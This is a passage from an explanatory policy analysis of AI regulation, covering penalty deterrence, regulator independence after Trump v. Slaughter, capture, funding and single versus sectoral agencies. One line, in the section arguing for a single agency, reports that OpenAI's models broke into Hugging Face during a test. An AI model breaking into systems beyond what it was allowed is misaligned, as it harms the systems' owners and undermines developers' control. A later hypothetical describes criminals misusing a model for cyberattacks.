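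Approving a model for homework help would not show whether it was safe as a companion or a source of medical advice. The FDA faces a similar problem because doctors may prescribe drugs for uses the agency has not approved. But a doctor is trained and can examine the patient, while a lonely teenager can start using a homework assistant as a companion without any professional guidance.

An agency could instead test a model for a few specific dangers, which does not require a list of all the model's uses. For example, it might ask people without training in biology to plan a laboratory procedure, randomly assigning some to use the model and others to use only a search engine, and measure how much further those with the model got. The agency could refuse approval if the model helped too much, but a pass would show only that the model's risk was acceptable for the danger tested.

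### A drug regulator's mission and a finance bureau's design

Hilbert proposes a new US agency for AI that would combine the FDA's preventive mission with the administrative design of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. The argument has six premises:

1. Lawsuits take years, while chatbots can harm people every week. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert calculates as 630,000 people.
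2. Testing institutes cannot enforce anything, and existing regulators have powers only in their own fields.
3. AI systems are so opaque that overseeing them takes expertise that ordinary courts lack.
4. The harm could be so severe or widespread that somebody must be able to prevent it, and courts mostly act afterwards.
5. AI fails about as often as products that already face compulsory checks. In an analysis of 151 audits, Hilbert and colleagues found that 8–10% of algorithmic recommendations were potentially harmful.
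6. Prevention can work without destroying an industry. The United States made airport screening compulsory in 1973, and hijackings fell from dozens a year to almost none.

The agency would set stricter rules for more dangerous systems. Simple systems with minor effects would be exempt. Some machine learning systems with serious consequences would need approval before sale, and ordinary lawsuits would cover the rest. Hilbert does not specify which parts of the CFPB's design the agency should copy. The CFPB took over powers that Congress had divided among several agencies, and it can inspect companies without waiting for a complaint. An AI agency would benefit from both features.

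The premises about expertise and the gap between existing agencies are well supported. The figures are less convincing. The 630,000 people are users with possible symptoms, many of whom might have had them without ChatGPT. The failure rate comes from algorithms that recommend content, not chatbots, and Hilbert would leave entertainment recommenders to ordinary lawsuits. Most food in the United States needs no approval before sale, so the comparison with food defects supports standards and inspections better than it supports approval before sale. Airport screeners knew what they were looking for, whereas an AI agency would have to work out which dangers to test for. Hilbert, who has been an expert witness in lawsuits over social media and AI, accepts that prevention may require costly adjustments.

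Delay is the most serious objection. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, so a model could be several versions out of date by the end of a ten-month review. Delay can also keep people on a more dangerous product. If the benchmark scores are a good guide, holding back GPT-5.2 for ten months would have left teenagers with models that were worse at avoiding manipulation. The agency could reduce this problem by testing for only a few severe dangers and allowing agreed updates without a new review, as the FDA does for devices.

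Cost matters less for the largest developers. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical application for a new drug, which would be a small expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training a model. Large trials would cost more, and the agency would have to compete with developers for people able to judge the results. The cost would be easier to justify for a model that might help someone make a weapon than for one that summarises meetings.

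Critics also fear that approval would *favour large firms*. OpenAI could spread the expense over hundreds of millions of users, while a university that publishes a model for free has no revenue from it to pay for a trial. The FDA waives the fee for a small company's first drug application, but the company must still pay for the trials. An AI agency could fund the tests itself and require them only for models above a certain capability level. It should not exempt developers merely for being small, because a small company can also publish the weights of a dangerous model.

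## When a penalty changes what a developer does

A developer may decide that breaking a safety rule costs less than following it. Economists usually analyse such choices with a model from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the likely punishment. In its simplest form, a penalty deters a company from a breach when

*pF* > *B*

Here *B* is what the company gains from the breach, *F* is the penalty, and *p* is the chance that the company has to pay it. The product *pF* is the expected cost of the breach, meaning the average cost per breach if the company took the same risk many times.

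### An early launch worth $50 million

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion can gain $50 million by launching a model before finishing the safety tests that the law requires. The developer puts its chance of paying a penalty at 20%. Even a diligent regulator might have a 50% chance of noticing the breach, a 50% chance of then bringing a case and an 80% chance of winning in court, which makes the overall chance 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%.

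The penalty must exceed $250 million to deter the launch, because 20% of $250 million is exactly what the company gains.

| Type of penalty | Most the company could pay | Expected cost | Does it deter the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of $1 million | $1 million | $0.2 million | No |
| $250,000 a day for 100 days | $25 million | $5 million | No |
| 3% of annual turnover | $600 million | $120 million | Yes |

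Under the fixed cap or the daily penalty, the company would make money even if it were certain to pay. The fine based on turnover deters the launch if the chance of paying it is above about 8%.

These figures assume that the company pays the maximum immediately. Google's recent Irish fine came six years after the investigation began. If the developer discounts future costs by 10% a year, a $600 million fine due in six years is equivalent to about $340 million today, and the expected cost falls to $68 million. If the regulator also imposes only half the maximum, the expected cost is $34 million and launching early is profitable.

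A regulator seldom knows how much a company gains from a breach. It may have a better idea of the harm, and can divide that by *p* instead. If the early launch would do $400 million of damage, a penalty of $2 billion would make the expected penalty equal to the damage. That is 10% of this developer's turnover, a larger share than either the AI Act or the GDPR allows.

A legislature can raise the penalty *F* by changing a number in a statute, which is cheaper than hiring inspectors to raise *p*, the probability that the penalty is imposed. But a ruinous penalty can lower *p*, because a court may hesitate to impose it for a modest breach. Severe penalties can also discourage a company from correcting a mistake. If the penalty for reporting an accident late is as large as the penalty for hiding it, a developer that has missed the deadline has little reason to come forward.

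In California, by contrast, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The second change probably lowered *p* as well, because a contractor who notices a breach now takes a greater risk by reporting it. Even the original cap would not have deterred the early launch, since the expected penalty was only $2 million.

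### What counts as one violation

The size of a penalty also depends on how a court counts violations. In the example, California's attorney general would need more than 250 violations at $1 million each. New York and Illinois allow $3 million for each violation after the first, so 85 would be enough there. A law can multiply violations in several ways:

- *Per day.* The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, the Democrat who co-led it. If the early launch lasted 100 days, the maximum would be $100 million and the expected cost $20 million. The breach would have to last more than 250 days before the penalty outweighed a gain of $50 million.
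- *Per model.* Counting models makes little difference if each one brings in another $50 million. But if the company launched large, medium and small versions together for a total gain of $50 million, three violations a day for 100 days would have an expected cost of $60 million.
- *Per user.* Florida's consumer law allows up to $10,000 per violation. If the company had misled its users about the tests and a court counted each user separately, just over 25,000 users would bring the penalty above $250 million.

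A company cannot be sure how a court will count violations. A cautious board may prepare for the highest count, while a more aggressive one may rely on its lawyers to argue for the lowest. A legislature that wants to deter both should define in the statute what counts as one violation.

### The maximum penalties compared

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Penalty | Who imposes or seeks it |
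|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | In force | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | Mostly national authorities |
| GDPR | In force | Up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | National data protection authorities |
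| California, SB 53 | In force | Up to $1 million per violation | Court, if the attorney general sues |
| New York, RAISE Act | Effective 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Court, if the attorney general sues |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Effective 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Court, if the attorney general sues |
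| Secure A.I. Development Act, with a federal AI Risk Board | Proposed | At least $100,000 a day while the model stays available | Federal authorities |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Proposed, since revised | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaching an emergency order | US attorney general; for most breaches, also states that opt in |

The EU's maximum fines grow with a company's turnover, while the American caps are fixed. For the developer in the example, New York's $3 million is 0.015% of a year's turnover, or about 80 minutes of sales. A percentage is less useful against a young company with large investments and few sales, so the EU laws also set a fixed amount.

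Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would set a minimum fine. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a developer would have to register its model and give the National Security Agency (NSA) the weights at least 21 days before release. The public can see when a company launches a model, so the probability of punishment, *p*, could be close to 1. But a fine of $100,000 a day for 100 days would total $10 million. Even if punishment were certain, the daily fine over that period would have to exceed $500,000 to outweigh a gain of $50 million.

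The bill would penalise a company for withholding its model, but not for releasing a dangerous one. The Risk Board would develop the tests that determine which models the bill covers. As the law firm King & Spalding explains in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the NSA would then offer companies voluntary guidance on security threats.

### Costs outside the formula

A public finding can cost a company much more than the official penalty. If the early launch were discovered and the company lost $300 million in profit because customers left, the expected cost would be about $60 million, even with California's $1 million penalty. But customers can react only if they hear about the breach, and they may stay if every competitor seems equally careless.

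Investors may demand caution, especially from a developer that sells shares to the public and can be liable for misleading shareholders about serious risks. An insurer can require safety measures before it covers a developer, or raise the premium after an accident. But insurance weakens deterrence if it covers the penalty, because the developer then pays only the premium. Many legal systems restrict insurance against fines for this reason.

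#### Managers

A fine falls on the company and, through it, on shareholders. A manager who ordered an early launch may have collected a bonus and left before the company pays. Personal penalties address this mismatch, and some federal bills include them. A wilful breach of an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could bring up to 10 years in prison, according to PolicyRisk. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence would allow up to 20 years in some cases, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

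Prison would frighten an executive more than a fine that shareholders pay, but prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. In a large company, they may struggle to show who knew, for example, that testing was unfinished. Managers who fear prosecution may also avoid putting their doubts in writing, which would leave investigators with less evidence. Personal penalties are therefore easiest to justify when a company defies a clear order, since its leaders can hardly claim they did not know about the order.

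#### Orders to stop

An order to withdraw a model takes away part of the gain from launching it early. Suppose the early launch earns $500,000 a day for 100 days, but if the regulator catches the company, it orders the model withdrawn after ten. A company that is caught then keeps $5 million instead of $50 million. If the company still has an 80% chance of escaping detection, its expected gain is $41 million, and the fine would have to exceed $205 million to deter it. If the regulator were certain to catch it, any fine above $5 million would be enough. An order therefore works best when the regulator can detect the breach early.

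The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only after finding that the risk remained. Unfinished tests alone would probably not meet that standard. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious federal bills on advanced AI, including a revised FRONTIER Act, and all three would let the government block dangerous models.

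#### Companies beyond reach

The formula assumes that the company can pay and that somebody can make it pay. Clearview has apparently left its EU fines unpaid, so raising them would make little difference unless authorities found assets to seize. Similarly, a start-up with $30 million in the bank can lose only that much, even if the penalty is $250 million. Even the largest developers could not pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, so the threat of a penalty is a poor substitute for checks before any harm occurs.

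Legislators can at least make penalties apply to rich start-ups with little revenue, which the three state laws exempt. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover a start-up with just over $50 million in revenue over three years if it had spent $1 billion on AI development.

### From advice to sanctions

A regulator that punishes every breach may drive companies that meant well to hide their mistakes. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion and become harsher only if a company refuses to cooperate. They drew the responses as a pyramid. Most cases end with advice, at the wide base. The levels above it are a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, and suspension and finally loss of the company's licence.

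Such a regulator would first respond to the early launch by explaining which tests were missing and agreeing a date with the company for finishing them. If the company missed the date, the regulator would issue a warning and then a fine. If the company still refused, the regulator would suspend the model. Once the company began to cooperate, the regulator would return to milder measures. Ayres and Braithwaite expected persuasion to work better when companies know that severe sanctions are available, which would let the regulator save its staff for the few that resist.

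Regulators need steps between writing letters and closing a company down. Without them, a regulator may never act beyond a letter, because closure would be out of proportion to most breaches. Withdrawing a widely used model could also disrupt hospitals and schools that had done nothing wrong. The European AI Office has most of the steps it needs, from informal dialogue to fines and withdrawal. California's attorney general can negotiate and then sue for up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 provides nothing stronger if a company pays and keeps breaking the law.

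Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them or sends them back, and breaking them is an offence. The state laws on frontier AI resemble this proposal but leave out the approval. A developer can therefore comply with a vague safety framework indefinitely, whereas an agency that had to approve the framework could reject it.

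Starting with mild measures is risky when the harm cannot be undone. A regulator can give a company time to correct its paperwork, but it should not rely on repeated warnings when model weights could be stolen at any time. A developer might also cooperate just enough to avoid the next sanction, then repeat the breach with its next model. The regulator can reduce this problem by setting short deadlines and treating a repeated breach as a continuation of the old one. It also needs reliable information to distinguish companies that comply from those that conceal their failures.

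### Paperwork without changed practice

Companies can respond to a rule by creating policies, forms and job titles while continuing to build products as before. Researchers call this symbolic compliance. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) found signs of it in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies.

A few of those studies looked at fairness testing in finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Companies often formally required the tests but rarely provided enough support or staff with the right skills. The testing remained improvised despite the legal pressure. In other studies, practitioners worried that documenting their systems would become a box-ticking exercise, and some struggled to keep documents up to date as models changed.

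The review also contains evidence that rules can have an effect. European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible AI, often because of the GDPR, and privacy ranked first in all four studies that compared practitioners' priorities. Since 2023, more companies have set up regular procedures for fairness testing, and some now count good documentation in employees' performance targets. Deng and colleagues suggest that just expecting a new law can lead companies to build expertise. The simple formula leaves out this effect, because a company may hire specialists before anyone can fine it.

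Most of this evidence is what practitioners told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so the review cannot establish how much of the paperwork was due to weak enforcement and how much to a lack of skill or time. Five of the review's nine authors work for Microsoft, which is subject to such rules.

The experiment in Gujarat provides stronger evidence about enforcement, although it concerned pollution. The legal limits and penalties stayed the same, but factories polluted less once their auditors had reasons to report accurately. Besides reviewing paperwork, an AI regulator could ask which launches a developer had delayed or changed because of its safety tests.

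## Independence, expertise and the case for a new agency

A regulator of AI needs independence from people who might interfere, such as a politician who wants a case dropped, and enough expertise to check whether developers' answers are true. If it lacks either, large penalties will do little to deter developers. Governments can seek independence and expertise in a new agency or in existing regulators.

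### What makes a regulator independent

Independence has four parts, and a regulator can have some without the others:

- *Appointment and removal.* Leaders are more independent if they serve fixed terms and nobody can dismiss them over an unwelcome decision.
- *Budget.* A minister who can cut the regulator's money after one case has a hold over the next.
- *Freedom from instructions.* A government may set general policy, but it should not decide which company the regulator investigates or fines.
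- *Distance from industry.* Officials should not own shares in the companies they supervise or be negotiating for jobs there.

An independent regulator is still subject to scrutiny. If a minister orders a regulator to close an investigation into a developer, the regulator is not independent. If the regulator decides to close the investigation itself, a parliamentary committee can later demand its reasons and a court can review them. This makes the regulator accountable, but it remains independent because neither body made the decision for it.

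| | European AI Office | New York's DIGIT | US Federal Trade Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | The Commission appoints its officials | Reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints and can dismiss | The president appoints commissioners with the Senate's consent and, since June 2026, can dismiss them at will |
| Budget | EU budget, through the Commission | Levy on large frontier developers | Congress, partly from fees on company mergers |
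| Instructions | The Commission takes the formal decisions | The superintendent can direct its work | The president can dismiss commissioners who resist |
| Distance from industry | Also promotes AI innovation | Deputy director came from an AI security company | No duty to promote AI companies |

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission's directorate-general for digital technology. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which protects the Office from national governments, but nothing protects it from the Commission itself. The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, yet it leaves decisions on fines for general-purpose models to the Commission, a political body with many other aims.

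The European Commission describes the AI Office as both an enforcer and a promoter of an innovative AI industry, and those aims can conflict. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also wants an international agreement on AI security, which the United States opposes. The Commission could delay fining an American developer to help negotiations on that agreement, and no outsider would know why the case had stalled. Nobody has produced evidence of such a delay, but the Office's legal position would not prevent one.

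New York divides the work between the governor and the attorney general. DIGIT belongs to a department under the governor, and in June 2026 that department had an acting superintendent, according to Markets Media's *NYDFS Proposes Stablecoin Regulation* (2026). An acting superintendent who hopes for the permanent post has an extra reason to please the governor. But voters elect the attorney general separately, so the governor cannot stop the attorney general from suing a developer.

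### What the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress created the FTC in 1914 with five commissioners serving seven-year terms. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor*, and Congress used similar rules for many other commissions.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these faults. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a wider campaign to replace leaders of independent agencies with loyalists. Members of at least eight agencies sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

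Slaughter won in the lower courts but lost on 29 June 2026 by six votes to three. The majority opinion in the Supreme Court of the United States' *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) reasons in four steps:

1. The Constitution gives executive power to the president alone.
2. The president can answer for how officials use that power only if he can dismiss them.
3. The FTC uses executive power when it makes rules, investigates companies and sues them.
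4. The president can therefore dismiss its commissioners at will, and Congress cannot prevent it.

The Supreme Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. It left open whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is an exception. On the same day, it ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could stay in her job during her lawsuit, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

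The Court also left open the possibility of protecting bodies that hold no executive power, and mentioned powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as a possible example. An AI accident investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board might therefore have a better claim to protection than an agency that fines developers, though the Court did not decide that question.

#### Does independence weaken accountability?

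The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* argued that presidential control makes agencies more accountable, because voters know whom to blame if one president controls them all. "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability," it wrote, quoting an earlier case. It added that agencies free from the president tend to come under the influence of Congress. Justice Neil Gorsuch went further and called the idea of neutral expert commissioners "quaint", according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the ruling turned the president's duty to carry out the laws into a licence to defy them.

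The majority has a point that someone elected should answer for general policy, such as whether the government regulates AI strictly or lightly. The argument is much weaker for individual cases, because voters choose a president on many issues at once and would seldom hear that the FTC had dropped an investigation into one AI company. A commissioner who expects to be fired for investigating a president's ally may never open the case, leaving no decision for anyone to question.

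The FTC had already yielded to presidential policy before the ruling. Only Republican commissioners remained when it cancelled its order against Rytr on the basis of the administration's AI policy. Voters could see who was responsible, as the majority would want, but a settlement meant to last 20 years ended after about one.

After *Slaughter*, the president could dismiss the leaders of any new federal agency with power to punish developers. Other recent changes would also limit such an agency. Caputo (2026) notes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that the Supreme Court has moved some penalty cases from agencies to juries and told judges not to defer to agencies' readings of the law. The administration has also made some career officials easier to dismiss. Congress could still require an agency to publish its reasons for closing a case, and it could let states enforce the same rules,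 because *Slaughter* does not apply to state officials.

### Three routes to capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to favour the interests of the companies it oversees. It can happen without bribery or even bad faith.

Money usually influences a regulator indirectly, through the politicians who set its powers and budget. Leading the Future, a US political fund, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It aimed to discourage AI regulation, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By mid-October 2026 it had reported a quarter without new donations, and funds that favour AI safety had become a major force in the congressional elections. Legislators who will decide an agency's budget now have donors on both sides of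 the debate over AI regulation.

Regulators gain knowledge they need by hiring people who already work in the field. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office's safety unit recruited one early member from Google and another from Britain's AISI. Such hires don't prove favouritism, and the greater risk comes from officials who hope to work for a developer later, because they have a reason not to annoy it. A waiting period before officials can join a company they supervised would reduce the temptation. But a two-year wait might put off researchers whose technical knowledge could be out of date by the end of it, so the regulator may have to pay them in the meantime.

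Dependence on developers for knowledge is harder to notice. AISI's access depends on what Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the developers' "goodwill," and METR felt a similar pressure when it reported on OpenAI. A regulator with legal powers can demand a document, but if its staff cannot interpret it, they have to ask the company what it means. Caputo quotes the late Justice John Paul Stevens as saying of a technical case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," but an agency that is also confused may defer to the developer.

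Expertise reduces this dependence but creates another difficulty, which Caputo calls the "capability-accountability trap". As a government becomes more sophisticated in order to control a new technology, courts, legislators and the public find it harder to follow what officials are doing. The usual response has been to make agencies explain themselves in writing, which has become increasingly burdensome. Caputo's example is a recent change to the US limit on fine particles in the air, which took three years and involved 700,000 public comments.

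Caputo suggests that AI could let outsiders search and test an agency's records cheaply, which could help a legislative committee with a small staff. But if the committee used OpenAI's model to check how an agency had treated OpenAI, it would depend on the company for its knowledge in a new way. It would do better to use several models from competing developers, including one that it runs itself.

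### How many people, and at what pay?

The Commission announced in May 2024 that the AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In early 2025 Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, counted only about 85, of whom about 30 worked on the AI Act. The Office has since grown to more than 140 staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that more than 40 of them work in the safety unit, slightly above the 36 that Stan reported in July 2026.

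| Body | Staff | What it oversees |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Office, regulation and safety units | 71, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027 | General-purpose models throughout the EU, and some AI products |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 150 in early 2025, by Voss's count | No companies; it tests models and studies their risks |
| New York's DIGIT | First full-time employee announced in September 2026 | Large frontier developers operating in the state |

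The figures for the two European units come from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. More than 30 companies received information requests in August 2026. If all 71 people worked only on reading the replies, there would be about two for each company. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission's team for online platforms started with more staff and with years of experience in competition cases.

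Pay limits who will apply. Early job postings at the AI Office offered salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, though EU staff pay little tax. Transformer calls this decent by academic standards but far below industry pay. At the time, the Office had not filled the posts of head of safety and lead scientific adviser. AISI also pays less than private companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with attracting top technical talent. Interesting work and a public purpose evidently make up for some of the difference.

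The comparison also shows that staffing and legal power are separate problems. In early 2025, Britain's AISI had about five times as many staff as the EU had working on its AI Act, but it had no legal power to make developers respond to its inquiries.

### Taxes, levies and fees

Suppose an AI regulator needs $30 million a year. It could get the money in three ways, and each would give it a different reason to be lenient with someone.

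| Source | Where the $30 million comes from | Incentive for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| General taxation | The legislature votes it every year | Avoid cases that anger the politicians who control the budget |
| Levy on developers | Ten large developers pay an average of $3 million each | Keep the largest payers in business and within its territory |
| Fee per case | 60 reviews at $500,000 each | Take on many cases and finish them quickly |

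New York chose a levy, as it had for cryptocurrency companies. A 2022 law required the Department of Financial Services to charge the cryptocurrency companies it licenses for their own supervision, LexBlog reported. A developer cannot withhold its share in protest at an investigation, because it must pay to operate a frontier model in the state. But if the largest developer left New York, DIGIT would have to charge the others more or shrink.

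Per-case fees suit an ombudsman, who has to deal with whatever complaints arrive. They are riskier for a body that approves models, since an agency known for refusing approval would soon receive fewer applications, and so less fee income. The risk is smaller when companies have no other regulator to turn to.

A levy set by a formula in statute seems the best way to fund the supervision of large developers. Taxpayers do not pay for it, and the regulator receives the same amount whether it closes a case or pursues it. Legislators could still weaken the regulator by changing the formula, but only by a public vote.

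### The case for a single AI agency

The argument has three premises:

1. *Expertise is scarce.* If ten regulators each need five specialists in advanced models, they have to find 50 people. One agency might manage with 20 and could give them enough work to keep their skills up to date.
2. *Harms cross sectors.* One model may answer patients, assess borrowers and write software. A fault in it can appear in all three places, and each sector's regulator would see only its own part.
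3. *Gaps are costly.* When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no US federal regulator had clear authority over the test that went wrong.

Europe's recruiting difficulties support the first premise well, but the premise does not establish that a single agency should have all the legal powers. The same 20 specialists could advise ten regulators from a shared technical team. The second premise justifies one supervisor for the models, though many harms depend on how a particular hospital or bank uses them. The third premise is the strongest, because advice does not help if nobody has the power to act on it.

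The argument also assumes that a new agency would soon work at least as well as the existing ones. The AI Office was still far below its announced size more than six months after it opened. A government that moved every AI case to a new agency at once could have weaker oversight for the first few years, while the technology continued to advance.

### The case for existing regulators

Britain relies mainly on its existing regulators, while the EU divides enforcement and the United States uses older federal powers alongside state laws. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares these and five other systems. It stresses that regulators with overlapping duties need staff, lasting funds and a workable way to coordinate. The framework scores policies as written, so it cannot show which arrangement works best in practice.

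Existing regulators know the fields they oversee. A medical regulator understands how patients behave, for example, and a financial regulator knows how banks hide losses. They also already have legal powers, whereas a new agency would need a legislature to pass a statute. However, those powers often cover only the company that sells a product, not the developer of the AI model inside it.

The third advantage is that companies should find it harder to capture several regulators than one. Suppose there are five regulators, each with an independent 30% chance of capture. The chance that companies capture all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, compared with 30% for a single agency. But the chance that they capture at least one of the five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Having several regulators therefore helps most when their powers overlap, so that another can take up a case that the captured one ignores.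 If each has sole charge of its own field, at least one field will probably be left to a captured regulator.

*Slaughter* also makes the chances less independent of one another in the United States, because one president can now replace the leaders of most federal commissions. State attorneys general are a better safeguard because the president cannot dismiss them. They have their own political interests, as the Texas case against OpenAI suggests, but all 50 are unlikely to share them. This is a strong reason for Congress to keep state enforcement if it creates a federal AI agency.

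### A medical chatbot

Suppose a clinic offers its patients a chatbot built on another company's general-purpose model. A man tells it he has pain in his chest and left arm. The chatbot advises him to rest, and he has a heart attack.

The medical regulator should lead oversight of the chatbot. It knows what a nurse would have asked, how to test the chatbot against doctors' judgement and when to take it off the market. An AI agency would have to hire doctors to do the same work.

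If a clinic's chatbot began giving wrong advice after the developer updated the model, the medical regulator could order its supplier to withdraw the product, but it might have no power to make the developer explain the update. An AI agency could demand the explanation and find out which other medical products use the new version.

The answer would be different if the man had asked a general chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims. The FDA's authority over medical devices depends largely on their intended use, so it might have no grounds to act, even though many people ask such chatbots about their health. This is a real gap in oversight, and either an AI agency or a medical regulator with a wider mandate would have to fill it.

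### A model used for cyberattacks

In a second hypothetical case, criminals use a developer's model to break into a hospital, a bank and a water company over one weekend, causing $40 million of damage. Three regulators examine the victims' defences. None of them can inspect the model, find out whether the developer's monitoring missed the criminals' requests, or order the developer to strengthen its safeguards.

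A single agency with authority over developers is much better suited to this case. It would see one misused model instead of three unrelated break-ins, and it would need technical skills rather than medical or financial ones. Most of the AI Office's safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe.

New York's DIGIT might never receive a report of this attack. The damage is far below the New York State Senate's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk, and the law's category for cyberattacks covers models acting without meaningful human oversight, whereas people directed this attack. The department that contains DIGIT could still examine the bank's security. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been a leading regulator of cybersecurity for almost a decade. That experience would be hard to rebuild in a new agency.

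The two cases support giving one agency authority over advanced models and their developers, while leaving existing regulators in charge of the products and organisations they already understand. Disputes would arise mainly when nobody yet knew whether the model or the product had failed. The law could make the regulator that receives the first report responsible for the case until the cause is clear, and require the AI agency to answer that regulator's technical questions within a fixed number of days.
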